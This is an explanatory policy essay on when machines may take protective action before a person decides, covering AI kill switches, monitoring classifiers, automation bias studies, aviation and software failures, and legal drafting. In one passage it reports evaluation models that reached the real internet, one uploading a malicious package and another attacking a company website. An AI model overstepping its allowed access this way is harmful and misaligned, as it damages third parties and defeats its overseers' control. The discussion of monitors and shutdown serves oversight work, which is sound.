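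In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can stop any of its research jobs on its most advanced models. Output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* that a job needs permission each time it requests more output from a model, and that Control Room denies permission to any job on its stop list. The delay arises because the permission system temporarily stores earlier answers. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission, much as a US reactor's protection system must go into a safe state when it loses power.

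Monitoring software can pause a job without an order from a person, or only raise an alert, depending on the risk. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards from training through release. Training now takes place offline, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

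The 35 seconds start when a person or an automatic system orders the stop. The first row of the next table describes what happened in the September incident. The other rows apply the newer procedures to the same incident, assuming that the alert again takes 12 minutes.

| Response | Time from the first successful question to the stop |
|---|---|
| Staff stop the run by hand, as in September | About 2 hours 42 minutes |
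| Staff take the full 30 minutes, then order a stop | About 43 minutes |
| The monitor orders a stop as soon as it raises the alert | Less than 13 minutes |

In the fastest case, detection takes up almost all of the remaining time. An alert after one minute would save eleven minutes, while eliminating the 35 seconds would hardly help. Anthropic, another leading AI developer, tries to stop the first harmful step. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and then alerts a person.

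Even an instant stop button can't help with an incident that nobody has noticed, and Anthropic had discovered some earlier incidents only by searching stored records. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes evaluations, built by an outside partner, in which models believed they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. If those runs took place one after another, detecting the first could have prevented the other three.

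Nothing in the companies' accounts suggests that a requirement for a human to make the decision caused any of these delays. OpenAI had meant its run to stop automatically, and Anthropic hadn't detected what its models were doing.

Unnecessary stops also cost money. OpenAI reported that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Suppose an unnecessary one-hour pause costs $50,000, and an escaped model would do $5 million of damage in that hour. With these invented figures, an automatic pause is worthwhile under the earlier formula if the alarm has at least a 1 percent chance of being true.

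### Stopping a model and banning a user

The GDPR's prohibition on solely automated decisions doesn't apply to halting a training run, because that isn't a decision about a particular person. Revoking an AI agent's access, for example by cancelling the password it uses to read a company's files, usually isn't one either. Banning a user is a decision about a person, and the prohibition may apply if the user runs a business on the service and can't easily switch to another.

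How a company sets up accounts can make this distinction easier or harder to apply. When an agent works through an employee's own account, disabling the account stops the agent but also locks out the employee. Security software can immediately disable an account used only by the agent, and the employee can keep working.

If a customer's agent starts sending thousands of fraudulent emails, the provider's software can stop it at once. An employee can investigate the next day whether the customer intended the fraud and decide whether to close the account. But if the software also stops every new agent the customer starts, this effectively bans the customer, and the provider may need one of the GDPR's exceptions.

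### Laws that require a shutdown switch

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut those models down promptly. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Stan reports, however, that on 18 September 2026 he signed an executive order instructing state officials to advance a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works.

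The bill that became Montana's Right to Compute Act (2025) originally imposed a similar duty on anyone who used AI to control critical infrastructure. They had to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The final Act instead requires a risk management policy that takes account of recognised guidance, such as the AI framework from the US standards agency NIST. That framework recommends having a way to deactivate systems that don't behave as intended. The Act doesn't prevent an automatic cut-off.

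Two bills in the US Congress differ over who would control the shutdown of an AI system. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would let the Homeland Security secretary order a company to slow or shut down a dangerous system. Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, which Senator Rand Paul blocked in September, would leave that control with the companies. A government order might work for a danger that develops over days, but it would come too late for a model that has to be stopped within minutes, so it can only supplement the company's own automatic shutdown.

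Experts also doubt that one switch would be enough. According to Bloomberg reporting that Stan cites, large models run in many data centres designed to keep working when one part fails, and the developer may not control all of them. Control Room covers OpenAI's research jobs, and the company has separate arrangements for taking down its public services.

A sudden shutdown could also do harm if a hospital or power company relied on the model. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when carrying out a full shutdown. Assessing that risk for the first time in an emergency could take much longer than the shutdown itself, so developers and their customers would need to plan beforehand.

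## Are people better than machines at these decisions?

People don't reliably make better decisions than machines, even when they have plenty of time. In experiments, giving a person the final decision tends to improve results when people are better than the machine at the task, and to worsen them when the machine is better. Reviewers also miss many of a machine's mistakes. The case for a human decision is strongest where nobody can undo a mistake, or where one faulty rule affects thousands of places at once.

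### Green's survey of oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on such oversight. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

Green objects that most research suggests people can't do what these policies require. For example, London police who checked matches from live face recognition judged three times as many to be correct as actually were. American judges often override software that predicts a defendant's risk, but mostly to detain people it recommended releasing. Whether that is a mistake depends partly on how one weighs liberty against crime. Green also cites evidence that judges treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the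 same score, which is harder to defend.

Some evidence does favor human judgment. Green notes that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many errors made by software that scored the risk to children.

He also objects that human oversight makes bad software easier to adopt, because the people who chose it can blame whoever operates it. For example, after Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong face recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, even though he had put the system's error rate at 96 percent.

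Green's alternative is institutional oversight. An agency would have to justify the software in writing, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it before anyone used it. Green would let trustworthy software decide mostly alone where a decision needs little discretion, which seems to describe a well-tested gas valve. He would leave decisions entirely to people where the software is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion, which may well describe judging whether a benefit claimant meant to cheat. His argument therefore supports withdrawing faulty software, not removing the person and letting it run.

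### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as a prior-approval law requires.

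The results are in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

| Comparison | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for tasks that involve choosing between options | −0.27 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
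| The same, where people were better alone | +0.46 |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |

AI helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy, the AI with 73 percent and the two together with 69 percent, so giving people the final decision added four mistakes per hundred reviews compared with the AI alone. When the same experiment tested classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

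These averages combine experiments with very different results, and the tasks researchers choose may not resemble those in real workplaces. The AI systems tested are also old, and AI has improved a great deal since, so more decisions probably now belong in the row where the AI is better alone.

### Newer tests of human reviewers

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of time pressure in *Stuck on Suggestions*. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate beside each image. Half of the images had a time limit.

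The AI made the experts more accurate overall. But in about 7 percent of the aided estimates, an expert moved from the right side of a clinical threshold to the wrong side, in line with a mistaken AI estimate. The time limit didn't make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. Some of the reversals might have happened without the AI, because people seldom give the same estimate twice. Experts with more years of practice relied on the AI less.

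AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks by themselves, give a reviewer much more to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills oversaw a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a planted defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, yet they fixed 28 of 71 defects. In 79 percent of the failures for which they gave a rating, they were confident or very confident that the code met every requirement.

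Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57 percent. Having just seen a failure also seemed to help. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only one of eleven when a faultless task came in between, although these numbers are small. Participants also spent almost twice as long on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, but part of that time presumably went into the repair.

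Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) introduced a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve employees of a technology company tested it. They were 77 percent accurate with the new screen and 73 percent accurate with the ordinary one, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a group. They found errors faster with the new screen, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the answer was right (4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.6).

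Explanations can even make things worse. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by AI led people to rely more on its predictions, mainly the wrong ones, and people's accuracy hardly changed.

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks in which a mistake harmed nobody. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work. A safety engineer who knows the plant and would be held responsible for an accident may do much better than a paid study participant.

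### How approval becomes a signature

Automation bias can lead people to follow a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine gave no alert. Requiring a person to approve protective actions beforehand can correct only some mistakes of the first kind. A reviewer who sees only the machine's alarms can reject a false alarm but won't see a hazard the machine missed.

People also approve without checking for reasons other than bias. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which people who keep receiving requests stop paying attention to them. They also argue that people lose the skill to judge the work once they stop doing it themselves. According to the EDPS, operators may also hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if its recommendation turns out to have been right.

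Anthropic ran the largest test of approval fatigue, and it has an interest in the result. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why the company replaced most human approvals in its coding agent with an automatic check. Anthropic had hired 1,053 testers to work with the agent and approve its commands, and once in each session it replaced a request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6 percent), while the automatic check stopped 937 (89 percent). Testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

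Requiring a human signature as well as the automatic check would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, because testers stopped only six that the check had let through. That gain of about half a percentage point would have required every command to wait for a person.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the check blocked in this test, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 percent. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. But real users aren't obviously more careful. They approve 97 percent of requests to run individual commands, though most of those commands are probably safe. They reject 39 percent of the whole plans that the agent presents for approval, so people may give more thought to a few large decisions than to many small ones.

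Suppose software proposes 1,000 protective actions a day, 50 of them mistaken, and reviewers spend three minutes on each action. If they catch mistakes at the testers' rate, they spend 50 hours a day to prevent about seven mistakes. They approve the other 43, and the 950 correct actions start at least three minutes late.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act requires the company that supplies the system to help overseers stay alert to automation bias, but the employer using it controls the workload, training and working conditions that also cause the bias. The duty would also be hard to enforce, because one wrong approval doesn't prove bias. Reviewers who worry too much about trusting the machine may also reject correct outputs, and if they reject a correct alarm, they miss a hazard.

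### The Boeing 737 MAX

The best argument for requiring a human to make the decision is that a person may notice when a machine is responding to something that isn't there. This is a stronger argument than the claim that people make fewer mistakes on average.

Boeing gave the 737 MAX a function called MCAS, which automatically pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. This was meant to prevent the wings from losing lift. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.

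On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times, and the captain kept countering it. Soon after he handed control to the first officer, the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, another faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

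If MCAS had needed a pilot's agreement before pushing the nose down, both crashes would probably have been avoided. The pilots' other instruments gave no sign that the aircraft was climbing too steeply. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different Lion Air crew faced the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor that MCAS used, and landed safely.

But a right to override wasn't enough. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to correct its pitch with the manual wheel. Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. The EDPS also blames poor transparency and inadequate training, and Boeing had left MCAS out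 of the pilots' manual.

Boeing repaired MCAS without requiring pilots to approve its actions. The system now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree, acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep, and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back. The crashes therefore justify distrust of an automatic action that depends on one unchecked signal, which either a person or a second sensor could check.

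### CrowdStrike and correlated error

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent an update to software that watches Windows computers for attacks. The update was meant to help detect a new attack technique, but it referred to 21 inputs when the software supplied only 20. As a result, the software tried to read memory it shouldn't have and crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's automatic test of the update failed to catch the error because the test was also faulty.

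CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, including machines at airlines, hospitals and banks. Staff had to repair many of them by hand, because a computer that crashes on startup can't easily download a fix.

This was a correlated error, meaning that the same mistake happened in many places for the same reason. Suppose that 1,000 hospitals each have a 1 percent chance per year of wrongly shutting down their network. If their staff make these mistakes separately, about ten hospitals go offline each year, usually on different days, and their neighbours can take the patients. If all 1,000 use one automatic rule with a 1 percent chance of failing each year, most years pass without a shutdown, but when the rule fails, every hospital goes offline at once. The average is still ten a year, but the harm is much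 greater because no neighbouring hospital can take the patients.

An average error rate does not show this danger, so a machine could make fewer errors than people in an experiment and still be the riskier choice for a whole country. The danger also extends to missed hazards, because an attacker who learns to evade one widely used detector can evade it everywhere.

People don't always err independently, however, because they may share the same training, targets and screen. Staff in the Michigan and Australian benefits scandals repeatedly passed on the software's averaging error. If two reviewers each miss 20 percent of mistakes and err independently, both will miss the same mistake only 4 percent of the time. If the same misleading display causes all their errors, both will miss it 20 percent of the time, and the second reviewer will delay the decision without catching any more mistakes.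 Separate human errors can also be harder to correct than a shared software error, because an engineer can fix one rule for everybody but can't fix the habits of a thousand reviewers.

Requiring a person to approve each block on each computer wouldn't have prevented the CrowdStrike failure, because the crash didn't result from a decision to block anything. A human check would have been useful when CrowdStrike released the update. If the company had first sent it to 1 percent of the affected computers and waited for the results, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged releases, though these leave the remaining computers waiting for protection against new attacks.

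### Actions nobody can undo

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and reported it as a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles. He was right. The system had misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches. Petrov used knowledge about the world that the system didn't have, though one case doesn't show that officers usually judge such warnings well.

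The earlier formula for interim holds shows why a launch differs from a stop. If a mistaken launch would be 10,000 times as harmful as waiting during a real attack, a launch is justified only if the alarm is at least 99.99 percent likely to be right. Nobody could show that a detector is that reliable, because there has never been a real nuclear missile attack to test it on.

A missile launch also can't serve as an interim hold, because a later review can't reverse it. Doing nothing until a person approves is the right default for an action that starts a catastrophe, but when the action is closing a valve, the leak continues while the system waits. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is consistent with letting machines stop other machines.

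However, a stop isn't always reversible. Stopping a patient's ventilator can kill within minutes. Each push by MCAS was reversible only while the aircraft had enough altitude.

### Which actions benefit from a human decision

When a machine often asks for approval, reviewers tire, but engineers get a record they can use to measure and correct the machine's errors. When an action is rare, the reviewer is less likely to be tired of approving it but has little practice, and engineers have few real cases from which to measure and correct the machine's errors.

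The ratings below are inferences from the experiments and cases above. They cover the quality of the decision but not the time it takes.

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Frequency | Case for a person deciding first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing one payment for two hours | Usually | One customer | Very frequent | Weak |
| Closing a gas valve on signals from two sensors | Usually | One district | Rare | Weak if engineers have tested it well |
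| Finding that a benefit claimant committed fraud | Only partly | One person | Frequent | Strong if the reviewer examines the evidence |
| Sending a new blocking rule to millions of computers | Only partly | Worldwide | Frequent | Strong for the release, weak for each block |
| Launching a nuclear weapon | No | Possibly worldwide | Almost never | Very strong |

Error rates aren't the only consideration in choosing between a person and a machine. The fraud finding, for example, depends on what the claimant intended, which earnings records don't show but a person can ask about. The claimant also has an interest in being heard.

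### What makes human review effective

Meaningful human involvement requires knowledge and authority. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that overseers also need control over their own state, which an exhausted person lacks, and the intention to do the job properly.

Employers can undermine that last condition. The EDPS describes experiments by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 recruitment and lending professionals. The professionals were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than a biased one, and they tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer whose employer loses money with every shutdown may likewise be too quick to call an alarm false.

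Workload also matters. In workshops by Faas and colleagues, people had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical weaknesses and concentrate on borderline cases.

Hiding the machine's answer from the reviewer at first can also help. Green cites experiments in which people did better when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the algorithm's suggestion. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the AI's two most likely answers did no better on questions the AI had got wrong. People who answered separate parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers didn't show the same overreliance. For a safety alarm, a reviewer could read a second, independent sensor before learning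 what the software recommends.

An organisation can test whether its reviewers meet these conditions by planting known mistakes among the real cases, as the coding experiments did. It should count both the mistakes they catch and the correct actions they reject, because a reviewer who rejects every alarm will catch all the false ones but stop none of the hazards.

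## How can a law keep the human decision and allow fast protective action?

A law can let a machine act first and leave the lasting decision to a person. Legislators have at least six ways to do this, most of which already appear in some statute or regulation. Organisations can abuse each of them, usually by extending the automatic action beyond its intended limits or neglecting the human decision.

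### Six drafting techniques

The broadest technique is to make the mandate depend on how an action affects a person. Article 22 of the GDPR does this, so it rarely applies to closing a valve. An organisation can avoid this test by splitting one serious action into many small ones. For example, a bank could refuse every payment instead of closing the account. A statute can prevent this by requiring the organisation to count the effects of related actions together.

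A law can also reserve only adverse or final decisions for people. California lets only a clinician refuse treatment as medically unnecessary, and EU anti-money-laundering law will require a person to take part in closing an account but not in blocking a payment. The easiest way to abuse such a law is to never decide. An insurer that leaves a request unanswered has not formally refused it, so California's law also covers delay. This approach also works badly for rankings such as transplant lists, where every decision that favours one person is adverse to another.

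An interim hold with a time limit gives the machine a small, temporary power. For example, UK banks may delay a suspicious payment for up to four business days. Section 5(4) of the Mental Health Act 1983, which applies in England and Wales, is an older model that involves no machine. It lets certain nurses stop a psychiatric inpatient from leaving hospital if no doctor can come immediately. The power ends when the doctor arrives or after six hours, whichever is sooner. The usual abuses are starting a new hold when the old one expires and using the whole period every time.

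A law can make an exception for time-critical hazards, so that the ordinary procedure applies unless it would be too slow. The EU's AI Act has such an exception for police use of live face recognition. A company can abuse the exception by hiring too few reviewers, because then every case looks urgent. Denying that company the exception would leave the public unprotected, so it is better to allow the protective hold and fine the company for reviewing it late.

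A law can also require later review to start automatically by a set deadline. In the US, police may arrest somebody without a warrant, but the Constitution generally requires a judge to decide within 48 hours whether the police had probable cause, even if the suspect doesn't ask (*County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*, 1991). UK police must similarly reconsider some automated decisions, though without a deadline in hours. An organisation can weaken this kind of rule by counting the time from when a reviewer opens the case instead of from when the block begins.

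Finally, a law can require an automatic stop, as US rules do for reactors and for brokers' orders. EU law requires new cars to have emergency braking that acts when the driver doesn't. Such a requirement removes legal doubt that might deter companies from building the protection. But a company can comply on paper by setting the limit so high that the stop never triggers, and a badly written requirement can force companies to keep an outdated method. The regulator therefore has to name the hazard and test whether the stop works.

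### California's automated decision rules

California's rules in effect let each resident require a human decision on significant matters such as a loan, a job or medical care. If someone opts out of having a machine make the decision, the technology can't replace a human decision-maker.

The California Privacy Protection Agency published its formal draft in November 2024 and adopted the rules on 24 July 2025, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)* (2025). The rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

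An opt-out without exceptions would be dangerous, because a thief could opt out of fraud detection. According to *Clarifying CCPA Requirements for the Use of Automated Decisionmaking Technology*, a summary by the law firm Kegler Brown, the draft dealt with this by exempting technology necessary for security, fraud prevention or certain safety purposes, including people's physical safety, if the business used it solely for those purposes.

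The word "solely" made that exception harder to abuse. If a delivery company used one score both to detect stolen accounts and to assign the best-paid jobs, it would lose the exception for that score. But the exception had no time limit and didn't require human review, so a company could have relied on it to exclude somebody permanently.

Accounts of the final rules differ on whether this exception survived. The National Law Review reports that a business needn't offer an opt-out if it uses the technology exclusively to detect security incidents, prevent fraud or ensure physical safety. But the final list of exceptions appears to begin with one for businesses that let people appeal to a human reviewer who can overturn the decision, and a later summary by Kegler Brown also gives the human appeal as its example. The regulator therefore probably dropped the safety exception, and a company preparing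 for January would be safer offering the appeal.

If so, the change helped people wrongly blocked by a machine without slowing protection. Both exceptions let the machine act immediately, but only the human appeal gives an innocent person a way to get the decision reversed. As in the UK, the person has to know about the decision and ask for an appeal. According to the law firm Coblentz, businesses needn't disclose details that could compromise their defences against fraud or threats to safety.

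The regulator also narrowed the definition of automated decision-making technology. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text (CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations)* covered technology that would "substantially facilitate human decisionmaking", which could have included software that warns a security analyst about a suspicious login. PYMNTS (2025) reports that the final definition covers only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decisions. Software that alerts a person and leaves the decision to them is now generally outside the rules.

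### Colorado's exclusions

Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before it had taken effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers technology that materially influences a "consequential decision" about a person's education, employment, housing, finances, insurance, health care or essential government services. Its definition of the technology excludes firewalls, antivirus software and spam filters. The bill also doesn't count activities relating to technologies used for cybersecurity, system reliability, anti-money-laundering controls, sanctions compliance or fraud prevention as consequential decisions.

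These exclusions don't make protection faster, because the Act doesn't require a person to approve a decision. A business only has to tell people in advance that it uses the technology, which it can do with a permanent public notice. If the outcome is adverse, it must explain the decision within 30 days and offer human review on request. A bank could therefore block a payment within a second and provide the explanation and any review afterward.

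The exclusions instead take away the explanation and the review. Secrecy might justify some of this, but the Act already lets a business withhold information that would compromise a fraud prevention or cybersecurity programme required by law. If a bank wrongly freezes someone's account for fraud, the exclusions remove that person's right to human review under the Act, even though a review would not delay the freeze and might not reveal how the detector works.

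The wording also makes the exclusions easy to stretch. Colorado's exclusions cover activities "relating to" the listed technologies and, unlike California's draft, don't require the business to use them solely for that purpose. A bank could argue that permanently closing an account relates to fraud prevention. The fraud exclusion also mentions "monitoring, and reporting controls required under state or federal law", and it isn't clear whether "required under state or federal law" limits the whole exclusion or only the controls. If it limits the whole exclusion, a fraud filter that no law requires isn't excluded.

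There is no separate exclusion for physical safety. This should cause little delay, because a hospital or landlord can still act first and offer a review later. This suggests that a law that relies on later review has less need for safety exceptions than one that requires prior approval.

Colorado also defines human review unusually strictly. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, must consider the available primary evidence, and may not "default to the system output". But a business has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the section sets no deadline for it. The attorney general must adopt implementing rules by 1 January 2027, which could add a deadline.

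### The Pentagon's rule on time-critical defence

US military policy on autonomous weapons has an exemption for defences that must act faster than a person can. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers five kilometres in about 17 seconds, which leaves little time for a sailor to identify it and ask permission to shoot it down.

Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), an autonomous weapon is one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Such a weapon normally needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before use. The directive exempts certain defensive weapons from this senior review if they meet all of these conditions:

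- operators supervise the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage;
- it selects and attacks equipment, such as missiles or drones, and not people;
- it defends a base with people in it, or a vehicle or ship with people on board;
- it intercepts attacks that are time-critical or that involve too many incoming weapons to handle one by one.

A separate exemption covers the defence of deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels, again only against equipment and under an operator's supervision.

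The directive requires every weapon, exempt or not, to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People can exercise that judgment when they design the weapon, choose where to use it and switch it on. They do not have to approve each shot, even for weapons without an exemption. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and the department must document why a weapon qualifies for an exemption before development and again before use.

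The exemptions are well drafted in one respect, because urgency alone isn't enough to qualify. A commander can't use them to skip the senior review for a weapon that seeks out and attacks people, however little time there is. The directive also includes a limited requirement for automatic stopping. A weapon that can't finish an attack within the time and area its commanders intended must end the attack or request operator input before continuing.

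Even so, military officials have misunderstood the directive. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said the policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an attack. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that no such requirement existed. According to Lawfare, some leaders treated the 2012 version as an effective barrier to developing autonomous systems. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that in June 2026 a defence official again described the directive as keeping a human operator in the loop.

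Pelini's remark is some of the better evidence that an unclear rule can deter lawful automation, because he was responsible for capabilities and requirements in an office whose work seems to closely fit the exemption for urgent defence. But it doesn't show that the Pentagon gave up a particular weapon, or that such a weapon would have saved anyone.

The directive's other provision for urgent cases is much easier to abuse. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", and the directive doesn't define the term or limit how long a waiver may last. Congress has since required the department to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of any waiver, with the reasons for it and its expected duration, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws. The provision doesn't give the committees power to end a waiver.

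Outsiders know even less about how the Pentagon applies the policy. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that after the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't make clear what level of human judgment is "appropriate" or who decides.

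The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, but no new version seems to be public, so the January 2023 text is the latest available. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how it would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. A critic quoted by Small Wars Journal (2026) noted that the executive branch can revise or waive such directives without Congress. Legislators could write the main conditions into a statute. A Senate committee approved rules on autonomous weapons in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

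### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any existing law. It applies only to holds that significantly affect a person, so it normally wouldn't cover an automatic valve.

> **Illustrative clause on automatic interim holds**
>
> 1. An automated system may impose a hold before a person decides, but only if it has specific evidence of a hazard and delay would probably cause serious harm if the hazard is real.
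> 2. The hold must go no further than necessary to prevent that harm, and a person must be able to reverse it promptly.
> 3. A person with the information, time, competence and authority to end the hold must review it within 24 hours of its start, or sooner if the regulator requires, even if nobody requests a review.
> 4. The hold ends at the review deadline unless that person extends it and gives written reasons. Holds based on the same facts count as one hold and may not last more than seven days in total.
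> 5. Every six months, the organisation must publish how many holds it imposed, how many proved unfounded, how many reviews were late and how many hazards it is known to have missed.
> 6. The organisation must compensate anyone who suffers a loss from a hold that proves unfounded, even if the evidence justified the hold at the time.

The clause includes the words "should the hazard be real" because a court could read a simpler test, such as "delay would probably cause serious harm", as requiring the alarm to be more likely true than false. Many useful alarms would fail that test. In the earlier bank example, a two-hour hold was worthwhile even if the alarm had less than a 1 percent chance of being true. The clause therefore bases the test on how bad the harm would be if the alarm were true, and leaves the regulator to set a minimum level of evidence for each kind of hold.

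### A suspected payment fraud

Suppose the €4,800 transfer from the earlier example triggers an alarm, and 2 percent of such alarms are correct. Paragraph 1 lets the bank's software hold the payment at once.

The bank can't necessarily take the full 24 hours, however. Using the earlier figure of €10 an hour for the harm to an innocent customer, a hold of *T* hours is worthwhile only if the expected harm it prevents exceeds the expected harm it does:

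0.02 × €4,800 > 0.98 × €10 × *T*

The left side is €96 and the right side is €9.80 per hour, so *T* must be less than about 9.8 hours. For a 24-hour hold, the alarm would need at least a 4.8 percent chance of being true. A bank with a less accurate detector should therefore have to review its holds faster, and a regulator could write that into the deadlines it sets under paragraph 3.

Criminals could also exploit automatic expiry by triggering 10,000 false alarms at once and waiting for the holds to run out. Reviewing them all within a day, at ten minutes each, would require about 70 people on duty at all times, and any real fraud they hadn't reviewed when its hold expired would go through. The law could let a senior employee extend a whole group of holds once, for a few hours, after recording evidence of an attack. Such extensions would have to be rare, because otherwise the bank could use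 them to avoid reviewing individual cases.

The reversibility condition would also rule out some holds, such as a day's delay to the final payment for a house. The bank would have to have a person review that payment within the hour or let it through. In the EU, the clause couldn't apply to instant transfers unless legislators changed the ten-second rule.

### A driver accused of assault

In the earlier example, a passenger reports her driver for assault ten minutes before his next pickup. The clause lets the platform's software suspend his account immediately, but the software should first check that the passenger took the trip. Otherwise, anyone could get a driver suspended with an invented report.

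A platform could use the clause only if it had no employee on duty who could act on the report before the pickup. On its own, this rule would reward platforms for cutting the night shift, so the regulator might set a deadline of two hours instead of 24 for suspending anybody from work. A large company could meet that deadline only by having staff available at night.

The expiry rule is hardest to defend here, because a man accused of assault can accept passengers again if nobody reviews the report in time. But without expiry, the driver would stay suspended because of the platform's failure, perhaps for months. Expiry is easier to justify if the regulator also fines the platform heavily for every missed deadline, because one employee can extend the suspension in a few minutes.

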